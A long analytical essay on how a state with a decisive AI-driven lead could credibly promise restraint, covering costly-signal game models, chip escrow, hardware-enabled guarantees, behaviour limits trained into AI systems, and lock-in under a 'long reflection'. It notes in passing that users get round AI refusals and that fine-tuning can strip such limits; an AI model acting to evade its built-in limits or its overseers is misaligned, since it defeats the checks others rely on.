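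Seip's "never" is too strong. In 1791 the members of France's constituent assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature, and kept to it. But most cases in this literature support Elster. By North and Weingast's account, Parliament forced limits on the English Crown, often violently, and William III accepted them along with a throne and money for his war. The superpowers that drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound others more tightly than themselves, and by Ikenberry's own account, the United States did the same after 1945.

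Elster's doubt implies that a dominant power is unlikely to restrain itself merely because restraint would be wise. Somebody else usually has to want the limit and have something to offer or withhold in return. Constitutional restraint can still be real, because a limit that others impose can be as reliable as one the ruler chose.

Ulysses also relied on others to bind him. He ordered his men to tie the ropes tighter if he begged them to let him go, and they did so because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing him or the Sirens. The captains in Myerson's court, the citizens in Weingast's model and the creditors of the English Crown had the same role as his men. Someone other than the ruler must still be able to punish him after he has got what he wanted from the promise.

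## Could a state with a decisive lead prove that it will not use it?

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep its lead indefinitely. It would therefore have little to fear from anyone it cheated.

No state has ever had a decisive lead. Some writers think the first state to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks might gain one by designing new weapons, launching devastating cyberattacks or finding a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. The United States could build such AI well before other countries, and a small head start might grow if AI speeds up AI research. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use its lead to threaten their survival as countries.

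One argument for restraint is that it serves the United States' own interest. Powell's reasoning about shifts in power implies that a rival that expects to lose everything later may attack now, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States would suffer badly in such a war even if it won. It made a similar choice at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable and gave up some of its ability to win a nuclear war.

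Private companies build the most advanced American AI, but foreign governments may not distinguish between those companies and the American government. When the company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the program as a sign of American state power.

### Why good behaviour today proves little

A government that wants to reassure its rivals can point to its record, but it built that record while other states could still hurt it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. It can also weaken promises backed by penalties, because a fine that would be painful today might mean little once AI had made the country's economy many times larger.

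The other difficulty has been called the type-shift problem. A state's "type" is how much its leaders would want to use a decisive lead, and it can change at the next election. It can also change without a change of leaders, who may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Nobody in any government has held power on this scale, so even a long career of moderation is weak evidence of what an official would do with it.

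### Four costly signals

Private assurances between diplomats are "cheap talk", since a government that means to cheat can give them as easily as one that doesn't. A costly signal is an action with a large enough downside that an insincere government might not take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs, by spending money immediately on something like a troop mobilisation.

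Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct affects that cost. Combining the possibilities gives four signals. The examples in the table apply them to a promise of restraint.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Paying for a large research programme on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty |
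| Installment cost | Later | No | Committing to fund that programme every year |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | Making a public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets the money back | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

Quek ran experiments on how believable people found each signal. All four increased credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, though judging an ordinary signal is very different from judging a state that others may soon be unable to punish.

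Public vows rely on audience costs, the penalties a leader faces for visibly breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive lead might hardly need to deal with them. Patell and Guest think breaking a vow would still carry some penalty, because a country that could simply outgrow its rivals might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

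### The leader and the rival

The appendices of *Demonstrating Restraint* set out a simple game in which a leading state is on course for a decisive advantage. Dominating others is worth V to the state if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. The state knows which type it is, but its rival doesn't.

The leader first decides whether to promise restraint, with a penalty of m for breaking the promise. The rival then decides whether to attack before the leader gets too strong. An attack would lower each side's payoff by c. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it. In the table, V is 100, c is 20, and domination would lower the rival's payoff by 200.

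| Outcome after a promise | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks early | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| The rival waits and the leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits and the leader breaks its promise | −m | 100 − m | −200 |

Suppose only restrained leaders made the promise, so the rival could safely trust anyone who made it. An aggressive leader that said nothing would provoke an attack and lose 20. If it made the promise, it would avoid the war and could then either keep its word, for a payoff of 0, or break it, for a payoff of 100 − m. Whatever the size of m, it would get at least 0 by choosing the better option. The aggressive leader therefore always makes the promise too, and the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

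The promise can still keep the peace if the penalty, m, is large enough. When m is 100 or more, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking its word, so the rival can wait without knowing which type it faces. When m is only 60, an aggressive leader will make the promise, wait for its advantage, and then break its word for a net gain of 40.

The promise reveals an aggressive leader only if that leader also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up and become dangerous. Let r be the loss it expects from leaving the advantage unused. The leader will stay silent and accept a war, losing 20, only if making the promise would be at least as bad. Promising and then cheating gives it 100 − m, so m must be at least 120. Promising and keeping its word gives it −r, so r must be at least 20. The rival can then identify the aggressive leader, but only because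 that leader chose war over making the promise.

If the fear is milder, with r at 10, the aggressive leader prefers promising to fighting, and a penalty of 110 is enough to make it keep the promise.

### Why sunk costs fail

Suppose the leader could destroy 50 units of its own wealth to show good faith. An aggressive leader would do this, because it would still come out 50 units ahead after dominating everyone. A restrained leader would refuse, because it is only trying to avoid a war that would cost it 20. The aggressive leader would destroy up to 120 units and the restrained one only up to 20, so any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

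Sunk costs can make a threat credible because a government that intends to fight has more reason to pay for mobilising its army than one that is bluffing. They don't work for a promise of restraint, because a state that plans to break the promise gains more from being believed than one that plans to keep it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leading state incurs them whether or not it keeps its word.

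A deposit that the leader gets back only if it behaves works much like a penalty, and in the game it too must be worth at least 100. Because the leader has already handed it over, nobody has to collect a fine from a state that has become too strong to punish. But in Patell and Guest's version, the leader also forfeits the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so with a deposit of 100 it would lose a total of 120.

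The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much the leading state would value permanent control over every rival. An aggressive state might value that control more than anything it could plausibly put at risk.

### When the leader's aims might change

Patell and Guest extend the game by supposing that a restrained leader has probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. If a leader that turned aggressive would use the advantage, the rival loses 200p on average by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it waits only if p is at most 20/200, or one in ten. If the rival would lose 2,000 by being dominated, the limit falls to one in a hundred.

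Even a tied-hands promise, which carries a penalty for breaking it, can fail when a new leader takes office, but only if that leader values domination more than the penalty allows for. A penalty of 100 would still stop an aggressive leader who valued domination at 100, but not one who valued it at 300. Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to guess how much future leaders will value domination.

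### Why partial reassurance might be enough

In this game the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody attacks. A real government would be much less sure. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other countries. Patell and Guest regard this uncertainty as the main reason to think restraint could work.

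Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 per cent chance that an American government with that advantage would use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 16 per cent chance of disaster. Given the losses assumed above, the rival will attack if that chance is over 10 per cent. If American promises reduce the chance of use from 80 to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to 8 per cent and the rival waits. If the rival were certain that AI could give a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the promises would have to reduce the chance of use to 10 per cent.

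The rival might also expect to catch up eventually. The leading state would then need to promise restraint only until that happened, which is much easier than promising it permanently.

Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest propose letting Congress see more of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes if the weapons come from AI. They admit that rivals might take such rules as a sign that these weapons are on the way. If announcing the rules raised the rival's first estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, the overall chance of disaster would go back up to 12 per cent, and the rival would attack despite finding the promise fairly convincing.

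### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest consider much stronger devices for a rival that is nearly certain it is in danger. They call these devices speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

One option is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. Patell and Guest suggest using advanced computer chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The arrangement could continue indefinitely because the United States could use the chips remotely. Money would be a poor choice because a sum that sounds enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and the United States could wait until the third party returned it and attack the next day.

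The main weakness is that a state able to overpower a nuclear-armed rival could probably overpower the host as well. The operation would be somewhat harder, because the state would have to overpower both at once, before the host could see the attack on the rival and wreck the chips. The United States might also bribe or threaten the host, much as Schelling's seller could pay a third party to release the buyer from his bet. And the threat of losing the chips would not deter an attack if the United States had enough chips at home to fight with and could quickly build more after winning.

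### Automatic punishment

An automatic system would not need a host willing to act. If its sensors detected evidence of an American first strike (a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation), the system would destroy or lock important American assets, for instance by cutting off power to military data centres.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar procedure. Any party could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect the accused state. The sanctions returned in 2025, but Iran is much weaker than the states that designed the procedure.

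Errors would be far more dangerous here. A rival that could forge evidence of an American attack could make the United States disarm itself. An emergency override would prevent that, but an aggressive American government could use it to escape punishment. The designers would have to choose which danger to accept, and a heavier punishment would make either mistake worse.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

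Even with penalties and deposits, the leader can still decide that domination is worth the loss. A foreclosure guarantee is an action taken now that makes a later abuse of power very difficult or impossible, so it would work even if the leader stood to gain enormously from domination.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Armed forces already fit some nuclear weapons with locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. These locks show that governments can restrict how individual officers use a weapon, but the government that holds the codes is still free to attack.

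An active shield would need to tell reliably whether an attack had begun, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might conceal a real one to keep it locked. Each side would also press for rules that it secretly knew how to evade. Even a perfect shield would reassure nobody if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to attack without it.

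A simpler rule might be harder to fool. Patell and Guest imagine a nuclear missile with a lock that switches it off when it enters a rival's airspace. The lock would only have to detect the missile's location. But that missile could not retaliate against the rival either. A country that fitted the lock to its whole arsenal would lose its deterrent, and if it fitted the lock to only some missiles, its rivals would still worry about the rest.

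### Hardware guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the restraint into AI chips. They would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could issue signed statements, for example that nobody had used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a particular AI system. Other governments could check the signature without learning anything else about the work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

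The second processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing to train any system above an agreed size. Most or all participating states would have to sign an update to change the rules. The device might require a fresh update every three months and stop working without one. A government could then no longer release itself from its promise, as Hobbes thought a sovereign always could.

The state could still leave slowly. If it makes its own chips, it could start producing unrestricted ones, though others would have time to react, and no single country can currently make the most advanced chips entirely by itself. Petrie and colleagues thought in 2025 that devices secure enough to resist a determined government could take several years to develop. Chips also cannot detect what people will do with their results. For example, people could search a computer system for weaknesses in order to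 repair them or to exploit them, and the chip could not distinguish between the two.

A secret flaw could make the arrangement worse than having none. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a state that finds a way to unlock its own chips and then refuses to sign any update that would free the others, so that it alone is not bound by the rules. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported on their use and enforced nothing. If one side broke the agreement openly, the other could immediately do the same. Enforced rules would be better only if a cheat could win within hours, before anyone could respond.

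Their simple model of an AI race suggests that two blocs would keep such an agreement under fairly mild conditions. Winning must be worth no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power, the first bloc to cheat must have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and both must believe that racing has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. These conditions don't fit a state that is confident of gaining a decisive advantage and places an enormous value on it.

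### Limits written into AI systems

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their systems to behave, and train the systems to follow them. The United States could have such a document include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which it already promised in the United Nations Charter. An AI system trained on that document would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, even if the president asked.

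This would be an easy statement of intent to make, and perhaps a slightly reassuring one, but it would fail as a guarantee at present because developers can't make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Users regularly find ways round the limits, and anyone who holds a copy of the system can remove them with a little further training. The American government would be very well placed to do that.

Developers could instead try to build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, but generally capable systems tend to have them. An AI that could not design weapons might still help scientists make a discovery that people later used to build them. Blocking all such research would also block many useful inventions, and few governments would give those up to reassure a rival.

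### The verification and succession problems

Almost all of these devices depend on the rival being able to check them. Patell and Guest divide this into two tasks. The rival has to confirm that the AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help trample it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about.

The first task is hard because the United States would want to hide how its best AI works, if only to stop the rival from copying it. The rival would also have to know that nobody had altered a system since the last inspection. The second task requires proof that no secret data centre exists. To get it, inspectors might have to track most of the advanced chips in the United States, which is roughly the kind of access that Americans asked of the Soviet Union in 1946. Hardware guarantees would help with both tasks, but only for chips that carry them.

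AI systems already help to design their successors, so a restrained system could help build one without the restraint. Patell and Guest consider making each generation refuse to work on any successor that will not carry the same guarantee. The guarantee would have to survive many rounds of redesign, and developers cannot yet make even a single system obey its limits reliably. It would also make a faulty system harder to correct, and the same technique could fix a bad principle in place as firmly as a good one.

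Similarly, a government could honour every restriction on its existing weapons while building a new, unrestricted arsenal. In theory, an automatic penalty could also cover building one, but the sensors would then have to detect a secret project, which is harder than detecting an attack.

### Congress and the first strike

Changing American law would be easy compared with all this. Presidents often use force without asking Congress, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report the use of force within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities". President Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and told Congress afterwards, and the Senate rejected a proposal to require congressional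 approval for further attacks.

Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike. This would give opponents a chance to object and make a breach more damaging at home. The requirement would need to be worded carefully to cover attacks by AI systems. A bill proposed in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might do neither. Secret operations would need separate rules, because the president can limit advance notice of them to eight congressional leaders, or sometimes give none.

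Domestic law is worth taking seriously as a restraint, since President Trump obeyed the Supreme Court on tariffs after ignoring the World Trade Organization. But courts can strike down a tariff months after a president imposes it, whereas a successful first strike would be over before anyone could sue. Congress would also struggle to stop a president who ignored it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can order an end to hostilities only by passing a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. None of the reform bills that Patell and Guest cite, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, became law.

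Their remaining proposals are weaker still. A president could appoint officials known for moderation or adopt a formal policy against first strikes, but the next president could replace the officials and cancel the policy. Patell and Guest hope several such measures together would reassure a rival more than any one alone. That is plausible if each measure has a different weakness, but one determined president could undo many of the measures at once.

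### Is trust impossible, or unnecessary?

Some analysts think a state could not convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive lead against them. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed that great powers rely on the threat of sabotage instead. Under their plan, any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disrupt the effort, either covertly or by physically attacking its data centres.

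Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could deliberately build trust. The objection is fair, but the model lends considerable support to the pessimists' view. If the rival is certain that the advantage is coming and cannot rule out an aggressive leader, only an enormous penalty or a reliable foreclosure guarantee is enough, and nobody can yet provide either.

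Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticises the sabotage plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know when to attack, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable. Two governments watching each other for that point could easily start a war by mistake.

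Mazarr doubts that a decisive lead will arrive at all. He expects AI to advance in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and expects discoveries to take years to become factories and weapons. Under his plan, the two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to show restraint in using new capabilities. He thinks they trust each other too little for these promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on making each country hard to defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly recommends protecting American AI from attack and preparing to counter new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

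Others doubt that even very capable AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to be confident of stopping almost all of that power's weapons, because even a few could do unbearable damage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes conflicting views on whether advanced AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance.

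If the doubters are right that the United States will never have a decisive advantage, it would give up very little by promising not to use one. The promise might still be useful, because a rival acts on what it believes. Mazarr accepts that perceptions are at least as important as reality, though in February 2026 he thought neither Washington nor Beijing yet expected a sudden breakthrough.

*AI and Grand Strategy*, a CSIS paper by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, uses "restraint" in a different sense, taken from American foreign policy. It argues that the United States should take on fewer military commitments and concentrate on its economy, including AI. This might make the country look less threatening, but it would not stop a later government from using whatever power the investment had produced.

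### What the promise would leave out

The promise Patell and Guest examine covers only the survival of other states. A United States that kept it could still impose ruinous tariffs, seize a foreign president or dictate the terms of trade. It could also grow so far ahead that every other country depended on its goodwill. A narrower promise is easier to believe because the leading state gives up less by keeping it, but it is also less valuable to everyone else.

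Aarne and Petrie call this kind of promise a sovereignty guarantee. They contrast it with a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop any state from getting too far ahead. To maintain that balance, states could cap the computing power each may use, share the best AI systems or give one another a veto over large new projects. The leader would have to give up much more under these measures than under a sovereignty guarantee, so it would greatly prefer to guarantee sovereignty.

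The leading state's rivals have good reason to refuse a sovereignty guarantee. It might ban foreseeable technologies, such as much better missile defences, but by the time somebody invented an unforeseen one, the rivals would be too far behind to demand a new agreement. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that the rivals might press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have the military and economic strength to bargain for it.

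## Could an enforcer of humanity-wide restraint be trusted not to take irreversible steps itself?

A state with a decisive lead might go beyond leaving its rivals alone and use that lead to stop everyone, itself included, from taking steps that humanity could never undo. The best-known argument for restraint on that scale comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who think humanity may need a long reflection before it settles its future.

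### What the long reflection is for

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keeps it there. In the second stage, the long reflection, it takes time to work out what kind of future would be best. Only afterwards does it try to achieve that future. Ord suggests that the long reflection could last centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned ten thousand years and even a million.

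The case for waiting is that people are probably making serious moral mistakes. MacAskill pointed out in an interview that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally committed, thought slavery was justified. A society that settled other stars with its present values might spread an equally bad mistake across much of the galaxy, where nobody could correct it. Waiting would sacrifice little by comparison. If humanity lasts a billion years, waiting ten thousand of them is like waiting seven hours in an eighty-year life.

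Neither philosopher wants to forbid everything with lasting effects. Ord would postpone bold actions that might settle large parts of humanity's future until people were confident they knew broadly what they wanted. His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt very different bodies. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) mentions locking in values and spreading across the stars.

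They are less definite about who would prevent these things. Ord wants institutions that understand the coming risks and can act decisively, which might mean better minor agencies, a reformed Security Council or entirely new bodies. He fears that a single world government could turn totalitarian or make bad values permanent. He guesses that "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would work better, just enough to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone.

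MacAskill puts more weight on preserving many different societies. To keep any one culture from conquering the rest, he suggests international norms or laws that would prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law limits companies. He also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much worse lock-in of values.

Neither assigns enforcement to a particular state or body. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

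### Bostrom's case for strong enforcement

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, has made the most direct argument for a powerful enforcer. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people worldwide would want to do so.

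Bostrom thinks general protection would require two things the world lacks. Governments would have to watch people closely enough to catch almost anyone preparing an attack, and someone would have to stop governments from misusing the technology or tolerating its misuse. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A global institution could hold the power over governments, but Bostrom accepts that in theory one superpower could hold it instead, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

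A power able to enforce restraint on all of humanity would come close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and the definition doesn't require it to govern well.

Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government need never let anyone try an alternative. He also warns that a surveillance system that officials built for emergencies and left on standby would give a later tyrant most of what he needed. Bostrom deliberately reached no overall verdict. His argument gives a strong reason to want an enforcer if the hypothesis is true, but it leaves open whether people should fear the enforcer more than the black ball.

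### Objections to holding humanity back

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would need a world government, even if its supporters say otherwise. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he observes that within a few decades, small choices add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People who grew up under that control might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it forever.

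Hanson attacks a much broader ban than Ord proposes. But Ord's ban stays narrow only if someone can tell in advance which actions will be irreversible, and Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related objection. To make humanity safe enough to reflect, people would first have to make large, irreversible decisions about global governance and space, which are the decisions they meant to postpone.

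Readers debated Hanson's criticism on the same forum, in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One thought that even an endless reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity. Another expected advanced AI within a century or two, in which case a reflection lasting many centuries might end too late to matter. If the second reader is right, anyone who wants the reflection needs an enforcer early, before people have had much time to think about how to control that enforcer.

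The pseudonymous writer Larks (2022) argued in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that people who believe false things suffer for it under war, trade and scarcity. Without such pressures, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable or because people who doubt them suffer for it. Larks also pointed out that MacAskill's limit on population would apply first to the strongest countries. The United States and its close allies might already be able to conquer the world, so they might have to stop immigration at once and perhaps deport people, though it is hard to see who would make them comply.

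The philosopher Eric Schliesser raises the question of authority in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), where he complains that MacAskill never explains what entitles him and his allies to legislate for much of the future. He also finds it odd that MacAskill distrusts world government and praises military rivalry for its inventions, when two chapters earlier MacAskill feared that a war between great powers could end humanity. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of lasting lock-in came from conquest, so anyone who wants values to stay diverse should study the institutions that prevent empires.

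Even a tolerant enforcer would face people who reject its purpose. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser distinguishes between wanting a variety of values to explore and tolerating closed-minded people who dislike moral risk. A religious community that felt a duty to settle another star would experience a ban on doing so as an order to act against its conscience.

Schliesser was criticising a philosopher, but his objection is much more serious when applied to a state with an army. One reply is that inaction also shapes the future without anyone's consent. If the first settlers took the galaxy, they would not have asked later generations either. This is a fair argument for some restraint, but it doesn't establish who may impose it.

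### The ships that enforce a ban

A ban on settling beyond the solar system shows why the enforcer is hard to restrain. Suppose every state accepts such a ban until humanity has decided what to do with the rest of the galaxy, and a dominant power enforces it. The example is an extrapolation, since nobody can yet build the ships needed for such settlement.

A violator travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, 4.25 light years away. The ship would cover the distance from the Sun to Neptune in under two days, leaving little time to stop it near home. If the enforcer needs five years to detect the launch and prepare a pursuit, its own ship must average more than 11 per cent of light speed to arrive first. If it needs 20 years, its ship must average almost 19 per cent, which takes more than three and a half times as much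 energy as the violator's ship used, assuming the two have the same mass.

The enforcer therefore needs better interstellar ships than the people it polices. It also has to let its crews act alone, because an order from Earth would take over four years to reach Proxima. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes interstellar missions as needing self-sufficiency and probably some freedom to make their own decisions. A crew that can live off local materials for decades and govern itself is already close to a settlement. If the enforcer stationed a permanent garrison at Proxima to meet violators, it would be settling there itself, which is what it forbids others to do.

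The enforcer could reduce the problem by enforcing the ban early, with inspections of shipyards and fuel plants before launch and short-range patrols in the outer solar system. It could chase violators with small uncrewed craft that destroy a ship by hitting it and carry nothing that could start a colony. But those craft would differ from a settlement fleet partly in size and cargo, much as the same rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and the enforcer would choose the cargo. If one violator escaped the early controls, the enforcer would also have a good reason to build a long-range fleet.

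### Irreversible steps open to the enforcer

The enforcer might break the ban it enforces by sending its own colony ships. This is the easiest abuse to define, and other states would have some chance of detecting it.

The enforcer might instead enforce the ban in a way that nobody can reverse. It could dismantle other states' fleets, track every launch and watch the engineers who know how to build interstellar ships. Each measure would fall within its mandate, but after a few generations the other states would have lost the skills and factories they needed to resist it. The enforcer would then have a permanent monopoly of force without settling any planets, and there might be no clear point at which its temporary measures became permanent.

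An enforcer could become entrenched gradually without ever deciding to. It would train the inspectors, choose which research counted as safe and license the companies that built the permitted ships. Its language and legal habits would spread with the work. MacAskill notes that a culture can gain ground through immigration and population growth as well as conquest, and Hanson's point about small choices also applies here. Even a sincere enforcer could close off most of humanity's other futures over two or three centuries. Other states might see this happening but be unable to identify any act that broke the promise.

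A pledge to avoid "irreversible steps" would formally cover open settlement, enforcement and influence, but other states could use it mainly against open settlement, because they could rarely agree on when enforcement or influence had gone too far.

### Why one breach may be enough

The threat of later punishment cannot deter a breach that leaves nobody able to punish it, and interstellar settlement could be such a breach. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever took a system first could hold it indefinitely. Owners might trade some systems later, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who had started with which. An enforcer that secretly settled a thousand systems could admit the breach and still keep them. Nobody knows whether defence would be that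 strong. If it weren't, other states could try to reverse the settlement by war, but that remedy would be worrying too.

The promise would also have to survive many changes of government. Suppose the enforcer has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in each century, independently of other centuries. The chance of at least one breach is about 2 per cent over two centuries but 63 per cent over ten thousand years. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise for ten thousand years, the risk would have to be about one in 950 per century, and no government has come close to showing that kind of reliability.

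These numbers are a strong argument for keeping the reflection short. MacAskill is probably right that waiting ten thousand years would waste little of humanity's time, but the enforcer would have to avoid failing for that whole period.

### Revocable and irrevocable promises

Others have little reason to believe an enforcer's promise of restraint if the enforcer can cancel it whenever it likes, as Hobbes pointed out about sovereigns. They could rely on a promise that nobody can ever cancel, but by making one the enforcer would itself take an irreversible step, before the reflection that was supposed to show which irreversible steps were wise.

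An enforcer could build an automatic fleet to destroy any ship leaving the solar system, then destroy the means of switching the fleet off. Everyone could then trust the ban. But three centuries later, nearly all of humanity might agree to settle the nearest stars, or need to escape a danger to the whole solar system, and the fleet would kill anyone who tried. The enforcer would have kept its word but done more lasting harm than most violators could.

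Ord noticed a version of this difficulty. He considered the principle that people should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in. He found it elegant but thought people could improve on it by delaying dangerous choices or requiring a large supermajority for them. He suggested that even a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe might be very difficult to overturn, as many constitutions are, rather than impossible.

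Ord was writing about humanity as a whole. When one state holds most of the power, the promise has to be hard for that state to overturn. Foreigners would want a say in the decision, so requiring a supermajority in the state's own legislature would not reassure them much. A borrower's debt is binding even though the lender can forgive it, because the borrower cannot forgive it himself. Similarly, an enforcer's promise could be both credible and open to correction if other parties alone could release the enforcer from it.

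This is the most promising way out of the dilemma, but the promise becomes worthless again if the enforcer grows strong enough to force the other parties' consent. If each of them has a veto, however, a single stubborn state can keep the promise in force forever, which is the danger Hanson saw in requiring consensus.

### How AI could make commitments last

Until now, people have had little reason to worry about making a political promise too permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people can, would change this. Institutions drift because their founders die and their successors have other aims or read the founding texts differently. A digital system could store its instructions exactly, with copies in many places and codes that detect and repair errors. It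 could compare its working copies with the originals and replace any that had changed. In new kinds of cases, officials could consult a preserved AI that understood what the founders had meant.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue its agenda for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes agreements that could last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them.

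Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values, and that software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. Exact copying partly answers this, because later versions can be checked against a preserved original, which cities don't have. But it doesn't help if the world changes so much that the original instructions no longer fit. Schliesser objects that assuming an agreement among most of the great powers is close to assuming world peace. However, a single dominant power might not need an agreement, which makes the scenario easier to reach and more alarming.

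Developers cannot yet give AI systems goals reliably enough for this. If they learn how, they could make a system preserve a procedure for lifting a ban as faithfully as the ban itself. An AI system that ran the patrol fleet might enforce the rule for centuries, refuse the enforcer's orders to break it, and stand down when enough other states told it to. This is an inference from the argument about lock-in, and the arrangement would require other states to be sure that the enforcer had not built in a secret exception.

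In the same post, Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. He thinks MacAskill's regulations would probably make values converge faster than competition would. He offers this as a guess, and whether it is right depends on how the power is organised.

### Naming a few acts

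Ord's preference for minimal constraints points towards a short list of forbidden acts. Hanson, though he scorns the larger idea, allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times". Other states can check compliance with a ban on launches beyond the solar system, whereas a ban on all irreversible steps would leave the enforcer to interpret its own promise, as the United States did with its treaty right to intervene in Cuba.

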